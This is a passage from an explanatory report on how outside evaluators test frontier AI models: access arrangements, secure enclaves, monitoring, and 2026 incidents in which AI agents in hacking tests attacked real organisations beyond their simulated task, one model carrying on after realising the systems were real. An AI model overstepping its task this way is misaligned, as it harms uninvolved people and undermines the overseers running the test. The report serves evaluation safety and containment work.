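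Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have policies for storing, sending and deleting transcripts, and that they agree with the developer beforehand how many hours they have to report a dangerous discovery. Deleting dangerous material as soon as possible conflicts with the need to check the test later. METR, for instance, needed transcripts to find out that models had cheated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August 2026 Anthropic found a security incident from January by searching old transcripts. The company would probably never have found the incident if it had deleted the transcripts after 90 days.

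A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full transcripts, let very few people read them and give everyone else only the scores. It is best to settle the rules for sharing before anything goes wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which describes the security firm's own experience that summer, recommends doing this by agreeing on a framework for exchanging transcripts as evidence.

### Structured access

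Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester uses an interface that allows only certain operations. These can range from asking the model questions to fine-tuning it or inspecting selected activations.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights. The practical reason to send the analysis to the model is that the data it needs can be too large to send out. Suppose a model has 100 layers and computes 16,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number. That makes 3.2 megabytes per token, or 3.2 terabytes for a million tokens, which is more than the one-terabyte file of weights in the earlier example. A developer that allowed downloads this large could hardly limit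 outgoing traffic to prevent theft of the weights. If the tester instead sends in a probe that returns one four-byte score per token, only four megabytes have to leave for the same million tokens.

Structured access protects the weights well, but it gives the test questions little protection because the developer's servers process every one. The tester also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer named. The main burden is engineering, since somebody has to build and maintain each operation. A tester who thinks of a new method partway through may find that the interface doesn't support it. Researchers can reduce this problem by saying early what they need. The RUSI paper quotes a 2023 study by Bucknall and Trager that found "little clarity" about which functions would help researchers most.

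Nearly all outside tests of leading closed models, including those by AISI, METR and Apollo Research, have used some form of structured access. It is unclear how many more operations developers will allow.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the data in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. An evaluation in an enclave could work like this:

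1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers. Both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs a statement that this exact program is running, which is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint. If it matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
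4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

In principle, this keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer. It can also help show which model was tested. If the program outputs a fingerprint of the weights along with the score, others can later hold the developer to its claim that it released the same model.

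Tlaie and Farrell sort the technical protections for remote testing into five categories, which make a useful checklist for an enclave. *Input privacy* keeps each side's material hidden from the other, and *output privacy* ensures that the result doesn't reveal that material. *Input verification* confirms that the weights and questions are the right ones, and *output verification* confirms that the program ran as agreed. *Flow governance* determines who can change the rules. An enclave provides strong input privacy and output verification. It doesn't protect output privacy if the agreed program is badly written, because it will run even a program that prints the weights.

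Testing inside a secure enclave has substantial drawbacks. A leading model runs on many chips at once, and every chip and the links between them need protection. Nobody can look inside to find out why a run failed, so fixing a faulty test may take much longer. Domain experts can't read answers that never leave the enclave, so the method suits questions that a program can mark. Testing an agent is harder still, because the tools and simulated network it needs must either fit inside the enclave or connect to it from outside. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer and guard against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

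Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for protecting weights, but no leading developer appears to have published an outside evaluation of a frontier model inside one. The best first use would be a short, automatically marked test with secret questions, such as a set on dangerous biology, because the evaluator's privacy matters most there and the practical difficulties are smallest. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne also consider purely cryptographic methods, which would remove the need to trust a chip but are so far much too slow for the largest models.

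### Testing on site

In on-site testing, the evaluators come to the developer and work on its machines, ideally on a network with no outside connection. Only the conclusions have to leave the building. The evaluators can read confidential documents, talk to engineers and change their methods as they go, none of which works well through an interface or an enclave.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site access "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". The word "unfeasible" is now out of date. Since October 2026, a METR team has worked at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The team's job is to analyse risk broadly, so this doesn't prove that outsiders can run a full white-box capability test on site, but the security concerns about having them in the building have evidently become manageable. The US government's tests of AI for nuclear risks used the opposite arrangement,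 in which the model was brought into the evaluator's secure environment.

On-site work at the developer protects the weights from remote attackers but gives the people on site more to steal, so the RUSI paper recommends screening them. It protects the evaluator's questions least, because they are stored on the developer's hardware. It is also hard to scale, since a laboratory of virologists can't move to San Francisco for every new model and a small nonprofit may have no staff to spare. Apollo Research's difficulties at OpenAI show that a developer can limit an evaluator's work even after letting its staff in.

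The three arrangements suit different tests, and an evaluator could use all of them on the same model. Routine agent tests can be run through an interface, secret question sets belong in an enclave once the technology is ready, and questions that depend on confidential documents need people on site.

### When tests reached people outside

Hurel and colleagues focused on harm people might cause with access, deliberately or by mistake. They largely set aside harm the model might cause on its own, an omission that turned out to matter two months after they published.

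On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although their task was to attack a simulated network. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts it considers most serious all failed, and it has found no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

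Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3%), and both of its actions came from that run. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In a number of runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI notes that faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct ones.

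AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but at Irregular, which runs hacking tests for several developers, the connection was a mistake. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations from Irregular's test environment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident at Irregular involving its own models. In one scenario, the name of a made-up company happened to match a real website.

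Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Both companies say neither knew in advance that the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. Someone could have caught the open connection by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines before each run.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

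Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Reading a random 1% of those transcripts would have given about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The problem with automatic monitoring is false alarms. Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, because the test requires hacking. Even a much better monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms alongside six real ones.

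Monitoring where the agent's traffic goes is easier than judging whether its actions look malicious. In a test that is supposed to be sealed, any contact with an outside address is an error, whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic's later search partly used this principle. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the three known incidents and the fourth, from January, but no others as serious.

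Anthropic had already found the fourth incident in August, while it was collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. The first search in the company's own investigation had missed that set of transcripts.

### Was it the model or the set-up?

At first, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both weak operational security and two alignment faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

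The later view fits the evidence better. In the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it realised this. If the set-up were the only cause, the models should have behaved alike. However, three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models are safer in general. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates that concerned the company. They took those actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

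However the blame is divided, test designers need containment that works even if the model behaves badly, because evaluators test a model before release, when nobody yet knows how it behaves. The containment also has to make up for the safeguards the evaluator has switched off. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened.

### What the evaluators and developers changed

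AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed itself to three changes:

- **Tighter internet limits.** Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. AISI's other evaluations already had detailed network controls, and the hacking ranges were the exception.
- **Live monitoring.** A system built for the purpose watches each run and can flag or block actions outside its scope. The alert in July had come from general security monitoring.
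- **Redesigned tests.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task and limit in advance what it could then do. They also check that the task is solvable by the intended route.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations. The pause had lasted about two months, longer than the 20 business days that European rules give as a normal testing period, so a similar pause could easily leave a new model without an outside test. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, supported the move to live oversight. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes him saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

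Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing. The review would cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, logins, monitoring, when to stop a test and incident reporting. OpenAI planned to involve government institutes, evaluators and other developers.

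These are sensible subjects, and a written agreement on most of them would have prevented the misunderstanding at Irregular. But a developer that decides alone which tests are too risky could use the rules to refuse tests it finds inconvenient. A shared standard that evaluators help to write would be harder to misuse than a private one. The same standards should apply to internal tests, since the incident at Hugging Face happened in OpenAI's own testing.

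### How much realism is safety worth?

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and study their targets. Irregular argues that some tests lose their purpose without internet access, because a model that fails in a sealed network might succeed in the real world. A test that understates a model's ability could lead to a careless release, which might harm far more people than a test that goes wrong.

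This is a serious argument, but it applies only to low scores from sealed tests, which are ambiguous. If a model breaks into a well-defended network without internet access, that is just as alarming as if it had access. AISI obtained its Zero Energy results after tightening its controls, and they still supported the most severe rating in OpenAI's framework.

Evaluators can also recover much of the realism by supplying common tools and a saved copy of useful websites, or by allowing connections to a short list of approved addresses. A saved copy doesn't let the agent deal with live people or services, which is usually an advantage in a test of technical skill. Tests of deception need simulated people, and Anthropic's experience suggests that models may notice the simulation and behave differently.

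When a test needs a live connection, one layer of protection isn't enough. Suppose that 8% of runs would lead to action against outsiders, as in AISI's July test, and that live monitoring blocks 95% of these. Over 122 runs, there is about a 39% chance that at least one gets through. If network limits independently stop 95% of what the monitoring misses, the chance falls to about 2.5%. But the two layers may fail together, for example if the same person misconfigures both, so evaluators should test them separately. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures whether agents can break out of common kinds of sandbox.

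It is therefore best to run the sealed test first. If the model succeeds, a live connection would add little. If it fails, and the decision about its release depends on whether the internet would have helped, the evaluator can open a narrow connection for a small number of runs, with a person watching who can stop them. This takes longer than leaving the connection open from the start, and Irregular says developers typically want results in 48 to 72 hours. But a live connection could affect people who, unlike the developer and the evaluator, have not agreed to the risks of the test, such as the owner of a website that shares a name with a fictional company.
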